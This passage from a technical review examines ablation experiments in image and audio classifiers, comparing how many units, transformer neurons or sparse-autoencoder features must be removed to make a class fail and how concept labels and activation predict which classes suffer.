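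Twenty filters are about 0.1% of the network. Removing an equally small set can make the network fail on every class, so a small count doesn't by itself show that units are specialised for one class. Many of these globally critical filters are in early layers and respond to general features such as white or black areas and vertical stripes. If a researcher searched the whole network for the units whose removal most reduces accuracy on zebras, without checking the other classes, the list might include several of these filters.

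This is why the overall accuracy has to accompany any count for a single class. (Ghorbani and Zou also applied the method to a face classifier that was less accurate on Black women, and improved it by removing filters with negative values.)

### Neurons in vision transformers

Many recent image classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the picture into patches and represent each patch by a list of numbers called a token. Many versions add a token for the whole picture. The transformer's blocks contain attention layers, which pass information between tokens, and small fully connected networks called MLPs. MLP neurons are the closest counterpart of the units in a convolutional network.

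Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, needed to remove far more neurons to damage a class. They used the model ViT-Base, fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, which are grouped into 20 superclasses such as fish and insects. They scored each MLP neuron by comparing its average activation on one superclass with its average on the whole dataset. They then removed enough of the neurons most specific to that superclass to cut its accuracy by a target of 50% or 80%.

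The sets they selected contained 12.5% of the neurons on average, with a standard deviation of 6 points. ViT-Base has 12 blocks with 3,072 MLP neurons each, so 12.5% is about 4,600 neurons. Accuracy on related superclasses such as fish, aquatic mammals and reptiles tended to fall together, and the neurons selected for insects overlapped with those for other invertebrates. With the 80% target, the removals became much less selective. Pochinkov and colleagues think this is because the attention layers, which they left alone, still carried a strong signal.

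The transformer architecture alone can't explain such a large difference from 20 units. Pochinkov and colleagues targeted groups of five classes and chose neurons by activation, without testing how much damage removing each one did. A neuron can respond strongly to fish but have little effect on the model's classification. A search like that of Zhou and colleagues might have found a much smaller set.

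Some evidence suggests that a few neurons also hold a lot of information about a class in these networks. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) describes simple classifiers, called probes, that had to recognise one of 100 classes from the activations of a few MLP neurons. The score was the probability that a probe ranks a random picture of the class above a random picture of another class, so guessing scores 0.5. In the early blocks of an unpruned transformer, the single best neuron scored 0.782 and the best eight scored 0.884. In the late blocks, the score reached 0.963.

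The number of neurons a probe needs to identify a class can be much smaller than the number that must be removed before the network fails on that class. If 50 neurons carry the same signal, a probe can read the class from any one of them, but an experimenter may have to remove all 50 to erase it.

In transformers too, ablating components chosen for their role in the computation seems to lower accuracy much more than ablating random ones. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) reports that ablating circuits, which are groups of connected components that represent a concept, lowered accuracy by 33.85 points. Ablating the same number of random components lowered it by only 0.81 points.

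### Counting learned features instead of units

Since about 2024, many researchers have ablated features found by a sparse autoencoder instead of single neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of fixed directions, called features, most of which are inactive for any one image. Researchers use features because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and they hope a feature will respond to only one.

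*SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) reports the smallest count, a single feature. Flovik trained a sparse autoencoder on the final averaged activations of an 18-layer ResNet that classified images from Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. Each class had one strongly associated feature. Suppressing the church feature reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero, with minimal effects on the other nine classes. A vision transformer gave similar results. On CIFAR-100, classes shared more features and the side effects were larger, though still limited.

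One feature is not one unit, however. Flovik suppressed a feature by editing the weights of the final layer, according to

$$w'_{ij} = w_{ij}\cdot\max(0,\;1-\alpha\,|c_j|),$$

where $w_{ij}$ links unit $j$ to class $i$, $c_j$ is the unit's share in the feature, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit. Every unit with a share in the feature loses some of its influence, and at high strength many units lose all of it. The edit is therefore closer to removing a weighted group of units than to removing a single one. The count of one also depends on the class. Churches and petrol pumps shared a feature for towers, and suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but left churches largely unaffected. Flovik attributes this to the other features of churches, such as stained glass and steeples.

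Single features matter much less in some networks. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers suppressed eight selected features of an aircraft classifier one at a time, across the whole image. They tested each feature on the 50 images that activated it most. The score of the correct class fell by 0.098 on average, and the predicted class never changed. The classifier's evidence was spread over several features and places in the image.

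In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested larger groups of features in CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP can classify a picture without further training by comparing it with a short text for each class. Lim and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 49,152 features on a late layer of CLIP, then found the features that were active most often in each ImageNet class's pictures.

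With all features in place, overall accuracy was 64.82%, compared with 68.25% for the original model. When Lim and colleagues switched off a class's own top features, accuracy fell sharply, and it fell further as they switched off more. Removing random features, or features common to the whole dataset, made little difference until they removed many. This resembles the greedy result in AlexNet, but they tested each class's images only with that class's features removed, so the accuracy doesn't show how the same removal affects other classes.

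The number of features a class depends on also varies with the type of autoencoder. In *ClasSAE*, Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) compared several types on the same CLIP representations of ImageNet, each with 16,384 features. They trained a yes-or-no probe for each of 50 classes, removed 20, 200 or 600 features chosen for one class, and compared the damage to its probe with the damage to the others. A score near 0.5 means that the target class's probe fell to about chance and the other probes lost little accuracy.

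For one standard autoencoder, BatchTopK, the score was 0.450 after 20 removals, 0.266 after 200 and 0.051 after 600. Removing a small set of features erased the class, and removing larger sets damaged the other classes too. Stępień and colleagues also built an autoencoder that learns from the class labels during training. Its recommended version scored only 0.064 after 20 removals, but 0.479 after 200 and 0.517 after 600. Erasing the same class from the same model can therefore take about 20 features or several hundred, depending on how the autoencoder divides up the activations.

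In a second test, they trained one classifier for all classes and weakened each feature in proportion to its link with the target class. With the label-trained autoencoder, the target's accuracy fell 82 points more than when they shuffled the amounts of weakening among the same features. The other classes lost 1.1 points.

Two training runs of the same type of autoencoder can give different features. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained five autoencoders from different random starting points in each of three settings, using two vision transformers, and then paired the most similar features across autoencoders. Removing one feature of a pair closely reproduced the effect of removing the other in only 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the setting. Retraining the autoencoder may therefore change the count of features behind a class, whereas the units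 of a trained classifier stay the same.

### The counts side by side

The table gives the main counts with the choices that influenced them. "Balanced" marks balanced accuracy, for which chance is 50%.

| Study and network | Where | How they chose the units | Replacement | Number removed | Effect on the class | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, AlexNet, average of 365 classes | conv5, 256 units | greedy search for each class | zero | 5 | down 28 points | – |
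| Same | same | same | zero | 10 | down more than 40 points | – |
| Bau and colleagues, VGG-16, ski resort | conv5_3, 512 units | damage from removing each unit alone | zero | 4 | 81.4% to 64.0% (balanced) | – |
| Same | same | same | zero | 20 | 81.4% to 53.5% (balanced) | 53.3% to 52.6% |
| Same, average of 365 classes | same | same | zero | 20 | to 53.0% (balanced) | – |
| Ghorbani and Zou, Inception-v3, carousel | 17,216 filters in all layers | Shapley value for the class, without the top 20% for overall accuracy | mean | 10 | to 20% | – |
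| Same | same | same | mean | 20 | to 8% | – |
| Same, four classes | same | same | mean | 40 | dramatic decline | intact |
| Same, no target class | same | Shapley value for overall accuracy | mean | 20 | – | 74% to 8% |
| Pochinkov and colleagues, ViT-Base, 20 superclasses | MLP neurons in all blocks | activation on the superclass compared with the whole collection | neurons pruned | about 12.5% of neurons | targets of 50% and 80% | related superclasses also fell |
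| Flovik, ResNet-18, church | final averages | feature most active for the class | final weights scaled down | 1 feature | to near zero | minimal effect on other classes |

The two Places365 experiments agree closely despite using different networks and search methods. Ten of AlexNet's 256 units and 20 of VGG-16's 512 are both about 4% of the layer. But both networks were trained on the same collection, and both studies removed units from the last convolutional layer, where VGG-16 has the most units that match objects. Removing 4% of an earlier layer might have quite different effects.

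Training also changes how many units a class depends on. Dropout switches off random parts of a network at each training step, so that the network can't rely on any one of them. Zhou and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet in which dropout switched off half of the conv5 units at a time. Removing any single conv5 unit then did much less damage to the worst-hit class, and the network was about 2 points less accurate. But single units in conv4, the layer before it, became more important to individual classes, so the dependence had partly moved to a layer without dropout.

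Ghorbani and Zou tried dropout throughout a smaller network, SqueezeNet, which they trained to recognise gender from photographs of faces. Dropout lowered its accuracy from 98.0% to 95.0% but helped it withstand the loss of its most valuable filters. Removing the top 30 of its 2,976 filters still destroyed its performance.

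## How can a class fail while overall accuracy barely moves?

When Bau and colleagues removed 20 units, accuracy on the class "ski resort" fell by about 56 points. Averaged over the 365 classes of Places365, that lowers overall accuracy by only 0.15 points. This drop is smaller than the standard error of the overall accuracy, which is about 0.26 points for an accuracy of 53.3% measured on 36,500 pictures. Two equally good networks tested on different pictures will therefore often differ by more than 0.15 points.

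The overall loss in the ski resort experiment was larger than 0.15 points, however. Accuracy fell from 53.3% to 52.6%. If a class-point is a loss of one percentage point in one class, that 0.7-point drop equals about 255 class-points (0.7 × 365). Ski resorts account for about 56 of them, so the other 364 classes lost about 200 between them. The overall figure would be the same whether each of those classes lost about half a point or four lost 50 points and the rest stayed the same. Removing the 20 units may therefore have broken a few other classes as well. The total allows only four or five failures as severe as that of ski resorts, unless gains in some classes offset further losses. The same calculation for the bed unit of Zhou and colleagues gives about 73 class-points, of which youth hostels and bedrooms account for 38.

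Uneven damage also occurs in pruning, where engineers delete weights to make a network smaller. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) describes a finding by Hooker and colleagues that pruned image classifiers kept their overall accuracy while a small set of classes and unusual pictures accounted for most of the loss. *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (2022) reports that classes with high accuracy before pruning tended to gain accuracy, while those with low accuracy tended to lose it. In a ResNet-18 trained on photographs of faces, more pruning tended to raise accuracy on the largest demographic group and lower it on minority groups. Such gains and losses partly cancel in the overall accuracy.

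### From balanced accuracy to class accuracy

The 56-point loss is a conversion, because Bau and colleagues report balanced accuracy for single classes. The usual formula for one class $c$ among many, which *Modelling the Neuroanatomical Progression of Alzheimer's Disease and Posterior Cortical Atrophy* (2020) applies to three diagnoses, is

$$\mathrm{BA}_c = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right].$$

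For ski resorts, $TP$ is the number of ski resort pictures that the network labels "ski resort", and $FN$ is the number it labels as something else. $FP$ is the number of other pictures that it labels "ski resort", and $TN$ is the number of other pictures that it doesn't. The first fraction is therefore class accuracy, and the second is 1 minus the false-alarm rate.

"Balanced accuracy" has a second meaning. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to measures for image analysis, defines it for many classes as the mean of all the class accuracies. This equals overall accuracy when the classes are equally large, as in the Places365 validation set. That definition would give 53.3% for the intact network, so the 81.4% for ski resorts must come from the single-class formula.

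Writing $R$ for class accuracy and $f$ for the false-alarm rate, the formula becomes

$$R = 2\,\mathrm{BA} - 1 + f .$$

In the intact network $f$ is tiny. The network mislabels 46.7% of the 36,500 validation pictures, or about 17,000. Spread over 365 classes, that is about 47 false alarms per class, out of 36,400 pictures that belong to other classes, so $f$ is about 0.13%. Even a class with ten times as many false alarms would have an $f$ of only 1.3%. Leaving $f$ out gives these figures:

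| Units removed | Balanced accuracy, ski resort | Approximate class accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | 81.4% | 63% |
| 4 | 64.0% | 28% |
| 20 | 53.5% | 7% |

The network correctly labelled about 63 of the 100 validation pictures of ski resorts before the units were removed, and about seven afterwards. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 53–72% and 3–14%, so chance can't explain the fall. After each class lost its own top 20 units, the average over all 365 classes was 53.0%, which converts to a class accuracy of about 6%.

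This conversion assumes that a picture counts as a "ski resort" whenever that class has the highest score. Bau and colleagues describe their measure in words, as a balanced two-way problem of telling the class from all the others. *What is the Role of a Neuron?* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), the introduction to their released code, repeats the 20-unit result without giving a formula. But the numbers fit the assumption well. There are 100 ski resort pictures, so class accuracy must be a whole percentage. The converted values before rounding are 62.8, 28.0 and 7.0, which are all whole numbers or slightly below, as expected with a false-alarm rate of 0 to 0.3%. If the test had matched the 100 ski resorts with only 100 other pictures, every balanced accuracy would be a multiple of 0.5%, and 81.4% is not.

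The two measures also have different chance levels. A balanced accuracy of 53.5% is close to the 50% expected from guessing, but a class accuracy of 7% is about 25 times the 0.27% expected from choosing at random among 365 labels. Some evidence for ski resorts probably remains after the ablation, but it is rarely enough for the network to predict that label.

### Why 77.7% doesn't convert

In the opposite experiment, Bau and colleagues kept only the layer's 20 most important units for ski resorts, and balanced accuracy for that class was 77.7%. The formula gives $R = 55.4\% + f$. Here $f$ may be large, because a network with only the ski resort units left may label all kinds of pictures "ski resort". Its overall accuracy was 2.1%, so it mislabelled more than 35,000 validation pictures, but the published averages don't show how many of them it called ski resorts.

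Class accuracy could therefore be anywhere from about 55%, with almost no false alarms, to 100%, with a false-alarm rate of about 45%. Many combinations of correct detections and false alarms give the same balanced accuracy. *The Dutch Draw* (2022), a paper on baselines for yes-or-no classifiers, shows this in general form by writing balanced accuracy in terms of the number of cases a classifier labels positive.

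Suppose the reduced network labelled 20% of the pictures that aren't ski resorts as ski resorts. It would then recognise about 75 of the 100 ski resorts, more than the intact network does, but it would also mislabel some 7,300 other pictures. Only about 1% of its ski-resort labels would be correct. Balanced accuracy penalises these errors lightly because it weights the 100 ski resorts as heavily as the 36,400 other pictures, so one more correct ski resort makes up for 364 false alarms.

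The same leniency may account for some of another result from that study, that removing the least important units can improve accuracy on a class, because the network may be giving the label more freely. The figures for removing the top 20 units are less open to this problem. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the network can't have started to give the label "ski resort" to thousands of pictures that it used to label correctly.

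### The worst class by chance

Measuring accuracy separately for each class reveals failures that the overall average hides, but each measurement is much noisier. ImageNet has 50 validation pictures per class, so a single picture changes a class's accuracy by 2 percentage points. With 1,000 classes, a few will look badly damaged just by chance.

A single class can lose many points by chance when a unit is removed. Suppose the removal does no real harm to any class but tips some borderline pictures from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, so that the number of correct pictures in each class changes randomly with a standard deviation of two. Among 1,000 such classes, the largest fall will on average be about 3.2 standard deviations, or 6.5 pictures. ImageNet has 50 validation pictures per class, so this is a fall of 13 percentage points, even though the unit has no special role in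 any class.

For the 365 classes of Places365, the expected worst fall is 2.9 standard deviations, or about six pictures. That is only 3 points with the 200 pictures per class that Zhou and colleagues used. This estimate is somewhat low, because a class with four times as many pictures will also have more borderline ones. If each picture is as likely to flip as before, the standard deviation doubles to four pictures, and the expected worst fall is about 6 points.

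Removing one unit lowers accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points, a net loss of 100 pictures. This is the largest fall among 93,440 combinations of a unit and a class. If the changes were random, with a standard deviation of four pictures, the largest fall among that many would be only about 9 points. For more than half of the conv5 units, accuracy on the worst-hit class falls by more than that.

Zhou and colleagues also recorded the largest gain in any class from removing each unit, which gives a rough check on the noise. Random flips should produce gains about as often as losses, so if noise explained the worst losses, some classes would have gained 10 points or more. But they describe the gains as slight.

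Zhou and colleagues also compared removing single units with removing random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of units. To remove a random direction, they randomly rotated a layer's activations, set one coordinate to zero, and rotated the result back. They did this in conv5 of AlexNet and in the last group of layers of an 18-layer ResNet. The worst-hit class lost more accuracy when they removed a unit than when they removed a random direction. Noise can't explain the difference, because the random directions were tested on the same classes and pictures, so noise raised their worst-class losses too. Overall accuracy also fell more for units, but the gap was so small that they had to magnify the plot 1,000 times to show it.

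Bau and colleagues' average of 53.0% covers all 365 classes instead of only the worst one, so luck in single classes largely cancels out. The ski resort figure of 53.5% is close to that average, so their main example was a typical class.

### Choosing and testing on the same pictures

Noise is a bigger problem when researchers use the same pictures to choose units and to measure the damage from removing them. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes this error, which statisticians call circular analysis or double dipping. If removing a unit happens to lower accuracy on a class's 200 test pictures, the unit will rank high for that class, and measuring the damage on the same pictures will then make it seem important.

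*Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers*, a paper about diagnosing psychiatric conditions from brain scans, describes a simulation of how large the error can get. The researchers generated 80 cases for each of two classes, with 20,000 random numbers per case that were unrelated to the class, so no classifier could do better than 50% on new cases. When they used all the cases to pick the numbers that differed most between the classes, a simple classifier reached a test accuracy of 91%. When they used only the training cases, it scored between 45% and 56%.

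Image classifiers have far fewer units than that, so the error in ablation studies should be smaller. But a greedy search makes a new choice at every step, and the luck in each choice can add up. Zhou and colleagues used such a search, and the best reason to believe the collapse they found is that Bau and colleagues found a similarly severe one on images they had not used to rank the units.

Picking the worst-hit class is also a choice, and the remedy is the same. An experimenter could use half of the pictures to find the class that removing a unit damages most, then use the other half to measure the damage to that class. With 200 pictures per class, that leaves 100 for the measurement.

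Another safeguard is to remove an equal number of random units from the same layer. This shows whether the damage comes from the chosen units or from removing that many units at all. How much is lost from each layer can matter a great deal. *Input-Layer Starvation* found that in small detectors of attacks on computer networks, most of the uneven damage from pruning came from a recipe that prunes each layer separately, and was avoidable. The main studies used these safeguards to different degrees:

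| Study | Test pictures per class | Separate pictures for choosing units | What they compared the removals with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, Places365 | 200 | none described | random units and random directions |
| Bau and colleagues, Places365 | 100 | yes, training pictures | the least important units |
| Ghorbani and Zou, ImageNet, single classes | 25 | yes, 25 other validation pictures | other rankings of the filters |

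Removing the 20 units least important to a class is a weaker comparison than removing 20 random units, because the least important units are chosen precisely because removing them does the least harm. The contrast with the top 20 will therefore look larger than it would with 20 typical units. Random removals in AlexNet did almost no damage, and the same is probably true of VGG-16.

### Close rivals

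A class can also fail without losing much evidence. The network labels a picture correctly only if the right class scores above every other class, so what counts is the margin,

$$m = s_c - \max_{j\neq c} s_j ,$$

the score of the right class $c$ minus the score of its strongest rival. The label is right if $m$ is positive. Suppose a ski resort picture scores 10.0 for "ski resort" and 9.8 for "ski slope", another Places365 class, with all other classes far behind. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities of about 55% and 45%. If an ablation lowers the ski resort score by 0.4 and leaves the other alone, the probabilities swap and the network gets the picture wrong. If "ski slope" had scored 5.0, the same loss would have changed nothing.

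Whole classes also differ in how large their margins are. For example, the margins in two classes might each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, with an average of 1 in the first class and 4 in the second. Before ablation, the network recognises 84% of the first class and nearly all of the second. If ablation lowers every margin in both classes by 2, the network recognises only 16% of the first class but still recognises 98% of the second.

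Whether a unit matters also depends on what it contributes to the rival. In a ResNet, where the scores are weighted sums of the final averages, removing unit $k$ changes the gap between class $c$ and rival $j$ by

$$-(w_{c,k} - w_{j,k})\,\bar a_k .$$

A unit with equal weights for two classes doesn't affect the choice between them, however strongly it responds. For example, an airplane unit might add equally to the scores for "airfield" and "runway". Without it, the network could still tell the two apart but might confuse both with "highway". If a unit lowers a rival class's score, removing it raises that score, and the correct class can lose even though its own score stays the same.

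In the aircraft classifier of *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, suppressing a single selected feature lowered the correct class's score by 0.098 and its margin over the strongest rival by 0.113 on average, so the rival's score rose slightly. Suppressing random features barely changed the score or the margin. The predicted aircraft never changed, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed these effects.

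Removing evidence for one class can also improve accuracy on others. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports this in a model that classifies sound recordings. When the researchers switched off 26 neurons specific to both classical music and jazz, two genres the intact model had always labelled correctly, accuracy on country and pop improved. They suggest that the model had relied too heavily on these neurons and so misclassified other recordings. In a second test, on emotional speech, switching off 22 neurons shared by anger and happiness lowered accuracy on those two emotions, while accuracy on the others fluctuated only slightly. In both tests, switching off random neurons had less effect on the classes.

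The margin also helps to explain which classes suffer from pruning. *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* traces the uneven damage across groups of images to each group's gradient norm, which measures how steeply its loss changes as the weights change, and its Hessian, which describes how sharply that loss curves. Images near the decision boundary, where two classes tie, tend to have large gradients because the network's predictions for them are uncertain, so a small change to the network has a large effect on their loss. The paper proposes adding terms to the training loss that penalise differences between groups in gradient norm and in distance to the boundary.

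Top-5 accuracy counts a picture as correct if the right class is among the five with the highest scores, so a picture still counts when its class drops from first place to second behind a similar class. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* used this measure after removing a network's face-selective or scene-selective units, which had been identified with a separate procedure. The 7% for ski resorts counts only first places, so the network may no longer detect ski resorts, or it may rank "ski resort" just behind "ski slope" on most of the pictures.

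## Does a unit's concept label predict which classes fail?

A unit's label gives a rough idea of which classes will fail when the unit is removed. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowers accuracy on scenes with beds, and removing units that respond to faces lowers accuracy on many classes whose pictures show faces. But the label often doesn't identify the class that loses the most accuracy, and some of the classes that fail have no obvious connection with it. How strongly a class's pictures activate the removed units is a better guide, though it can also be wrong.

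The ski resort experiment can't show whether labels predict which classes fail, because Bau and colleagues chose the units by the damage they caused and looked up their labels afterwards. The labels of the four most important units (snow, mountain, house and tree) fit a ski resort well, but "sky", "person", "fence" and "roof" would also have seemed reasonable. The bed and waterfall units raise a similar problem, since Zhou and colleagues picked them as illustrations. To test whether labels predict damage, researchers have to choose units by label, or by what they respond to, and only then find out which classes fail.

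### Naming the worst-hit class

Zhou and colleagues also ran a prediction test, for which they trained AlexNet on Places365 five times from different random starting weights. Each network had 256 conv5 units. For each unit, they recorded the class that lost the most accuracy when they removed that unit. They then fitted a logistic regression (a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of its inputs for each possible answer) to the units of three networks and used it to predict the worst-hit class for each unit in the other two.

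They tried three kinds of input:

| What the regression knew about each unit | Worst-hit class named correctly | Units out of 512 |
|---|---|---|
| its IoU with each of 1,198 concepts | 38.67% | 198 |
| the correlation of its activation with the probability of each class | 38.28% | 196 |
| its selectivity for each class | 38.08% | 195 |
| average of the three predictions | 39.06% | 200 |

Zhou and colleagues point out that concept overlap did best of the three. But the two test networks have only 512 conv5 units in total, so its lead is two or three units, which could easily be due to chance.

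Guessing at random among 365 classes would succeed 0.27% of the time. Always naming the class that is most often hit hardest would be a better baseline, but it could reach 38% only if removing a unit hit that same class hardest for more than a third of all units. So there is a real connection between what a unit responds to and the class that depends on it most. The connection also carries over from one trained network to another, so it isn't an accident of a single training run.

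The score is weaker evidence of how useful a label is to a person. The regression used all 1,198 overlaps and trained on 768 units whose worst-hit class was known, whereas someone who reads the label "bed" has only that word. But the task was strict. Removing the bed unit hurts youth hostels more than bedrooms, so "bedroom" would count as wrong. The regression also had only about two training units per class, and for units whose removal does little harm, the worst-hit class is partly due to chance. Concept overlap therefore probably points to the right group of classes more than 39% of the time.

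Leavitt and Morcos note in their review of earlier ablations that removing a class-selective unit reduces accuracy on specific classes, but not always on the class the unit was selective for.

### Units with clear labels matter to many classes

A unit's concept label may be a poor guide to a single class even when it fits well, because units that match their concepts closely tend to be important to many classes. Bau and colleagues listed the four conv5_3 units that mattered most to each of 365 classes, then counted how many lists each of the 512 units appeared on. The average was just under three. Units on many lists matched their concepts more closely, as measured by IoU, than units on one list or none.

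They take this to mean that the network breaks scenes into parts, such as snow or trees, and uses the same parts for many classes. Zhou and colleagues had suggested the same reason for the weaker link between concept overlap and damage to the worst-hit class.

If this is right, removing a clearly labelled unit will usually weaken more than one class. A tree unit, for example, probably matters to forests, parks and orchards, so removing it to weaken one of these classes will weaken the others too. Removing a unit that matters to only one class would affect other classes less, but such units tend to match their labels poorly, which makes them hard to find by label.

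Some of this relationship may come from the way IoU works. A unit's active region covers 1% of all positions by construction. Suppose that a unit responds perfectly to an object that appears in only one class. That class supplies 1 in 365 validation pictures, or about 0.27%. If the object fills a share $a$ of the area of those pictures, the highest IoU that the unit can reach is

$$\frac{0.0027\,a}{0.01} = 0.27\,a ,$$

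so the object would have to fill about 15% of every picture in the class for the IoU to reach the 4% cut-off. A unit that detects a smaller object found only in that class will look uninterpretable, however well it works. Objects that appear in many classes don't face this limit, so the most "interpretable" units will tend to be the widely used ones. The size of this effect is unknown, and it could account for part of the pattern without accounting for all of it.

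Bau and colleagues also report that most units important to a class are more active on images of that class. This suggests a way to predict damage without any labels.

### Face units, dog breeds and seat belts

Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, chose units in a network by what the units respond to, using pictures unrelated to the classes they tested later. They borrowed the method from neuroscientists, who compare brain activity across a standard set of pictures to locate the parts of the visual cortex that respond most to faces, bodies, scenes or written words.

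The network was an AlexNet trained on ImageNet pictures without their labels, so no list of categories influenced what its units came to respond to. The training method, Barlow Twins, feeds in two distorted versions of each picture and adjusts the weights so that the two outputs agree, while each number in the output carries information that the others don't.

To find the selective units, Prince and colleagues used greyscale pictures of faces, bodies, scenes, objects and written characters (288 of each), plus 144 scrambled pictures. A unit counted as a face unit if it responded significantly more strongly to faces than to each of the other kinds of picture. They found body, scene and word units in the same way. They treated every position in a convolutional map as a separate unit, so their units are smaller than channels. The units stayed selective for the same categories on a separate set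 of 400 colour pictures.

These sets were much larger than the 20 units of the ski resort experiment. In fc6, the first fully connected layer, about 1,460 of the 4,096 units (35.7%) were selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words. In an untrained network, 14.6% were selective, but their preferences were weaker and did not carry over to the colour pictures.

Because the network had never learned any classes, Prince and colleagues trained one more layer on top of it to sort pictures into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They penalised large weights in this layer so that each class relied on few units. Top-5 accuracy averaged 61.5% across the classes. They then set all the face units to zero in all seven layers with rectifiers and measured the accuracy of every class again without retraining. They repeated this for body, scene and word units.

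ImageNet has no class called "face" or "word", so the researchers could not tell beforehand which classes would suffer. These were the ones that lost the most:

| Units removed | Classes hit hardest |
|---|---|
| face | several dog breeds, and objects often pictured with people, such as seat belt and cradle |
| body | animals and articles of clothing |
| scene | certain places and large objects |
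| word | insects, and objects such as padlock, wallet and dust jacket |

The ten classes worst hit by removing the face units were identified on half of the validation pictures, and their losses were measured on the other half to avoid circularity. Removing the face units lowered these classes' top-5 accuracy by 53.2 points on average, while removing the scene units raised it by 2.4 points. The results for body, scene and word units were similar. Across all 1,000 classes, the damage from removing one kind of unit had an average correlation of only 0.02 with the damage from removing another.

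These are losses of top-5 accuracy, so confusion with one similar class can't explain them. Confusion with several might explain the losses for dog breeds, because ImageNet has more than 100 breeds, and five similar ones could push the right one out of the top five while the network still recognises a dog. Seat belts and cradles have fewer similar classes, so their failure is harder to explain this way.

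Removing random units instead, with the number in each layer kept the same, did not produce these failures, and the damage no longer varied meaningfully from class to class. So the dog breeds didn't fail simply because they are fragile classes or because the network had lost many units.

Someone might have guessed from the label "face" that dog classes would fail, since dogs have faces and a network could use them to tell breeds apart. The seat belt failure makes sense only after one remembers that photographs of seat belts often show a driver. Hardly anyone would have expected insect classes to depend on word units. Prince and colleagues suggest that ImageNet contains little writing, so these units may mostly serve other things, and that insects, like letters, consist of thin lines. They cite a brain imaging study in which a region for written words responded more to insects than to chairs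 or cars. Both explanations are plausible, but they were proposed after the result was known.

The labels are a poor guide to which classes fail, partly because they come from comparing so few categories. The object pictures in the first set showed only cars and guitars. A "face unit" is therefore a unit that responds more to faces than to bodies, scenes, cars, guitars, writing and scrambled pictures, and the test doesn't measure how it responds to dogs.

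Prince and colleagues did find that classes that activated the units more strongly tended to lose more accuracy when the units were removed. For each of the 1,000 classes, they averaged the activation of the face units over the class's 50 validation pictures in the intact network, then compared this average with the change in the class's accuracy after removing the units. The correlation averaged −0.57 over the four kinds of units.

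Activation therefore accounts for about a third of the variation in damage between classes. That is a lot for such a simple measure, and it may understate the relationship, since a class that the network rarely recognised in the first place can't lose much accuracy. The result also held for other ways of choosing which units to remove. For face units, the correlation was −0.61 when the units selected were those that responded at least twice as strongly to faces as to anything else, −0.54 when only the most selective 1% in each layer were removed, and −0.60 when only face units in the sixth layer were removed.

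For random sets of units, the correlation between how strongly a class activated the units and how much their removal damaged it was close to zero, so activation predicts damage only if the removed units respond to similar things. The face units in different layers seem to depend on each other. When Prince and colleagues removed them from only the first five layers, the sixth layer's response to faces fell strongly relative to its response to other pictures.

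Using activation in this way requires pictures of every class, and anyone who has those could instead remove the units and measure the damage. Using activation is faster, because a single pass through the pictures gives the activations of all units, whereas measuring the damage takes another pass for every unit or set of units removed.

### Suppressing faces in a multimodal model

Two studies from 2026 repeated parts of this experiment in very different models. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a transformer that takes images, audio and text as input and outputs text. They gave every unit a fixed position on a 2D sheet, then trained the model further with a loss that is lower when neighbouring units respond alike. Units that respond to faces, scenes, objects or words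 formed clusters on the sheet, somewhat like the regions of the visual cortex.

One study identified face units by comparing units' responses to videos of faces with their responses to videos of objects. Suppressing the top 10% of face units in the part of the model that processes pictures reduced face identification to almost zero, but left accuracy on bodies, scenes and objects largely intact. Suppressing the body, scene or object units reduced face identification only slightly. The face units were only modestly selective, with responses to faces about 0.36 standard deviations higher than responses to other pictures.

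Suppression in this study is not the same as setting units to zero. AlKhamissi and colleagues computed a direction for each category,

$$\mathbf{v}_c = \text{mean activation for category } c \;-\; \text{mean activation for all other categories},$$

and subtracted a multiple of it from the chosen units. Suppose that a unit averages 3 for faces and 1 for everything else, so that its entry in $\mathbf{v}_c$ is 2. Subtracting 2 when the model processes a face leaves a value of 1, the level that the unit would normally have for other pictures. Subtracting 4 leaves −1, which is well below that level and may count as evidence against a face. A large enough multiple therefore does more than remove information, and the near-total collapse is weaker evidence of dependence than a collapse after plain ablation would be.

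This was also an easier test of whether the label predicts failures. AlKhamissi and colleagues selected units using pictures of faces and then measured whether the model could identify faces, so the category the units were supposed to affect was one of the four possible outcomes. The result shows that the model depends on the units for the category they are named after, but not whether removing them would also affect finer classes, such as dog breeds.

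A reverse experiment added the direction instead of subtracting it. Adding it to 15% of the face units made the model report a face for nearly every input. Doing the same to the body, scene and object units had similar but much weaker effects.

### Neurons for music genres and emotions

In the other 2026 study, *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono examined a transformer trained on unlabeled audio recordings. The model had 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each. They looked for neurons specific to classes that the model had never been trained to distinguish, such as music genres or speakers' emotions.

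For each neuron, they counted the share of recordings in each class for which its activation was above zero. They rescaled these shares to add up to one and computed the entropy

$$H = -\sum_{c} \tilde p_c \log \tilde p_c ,$$

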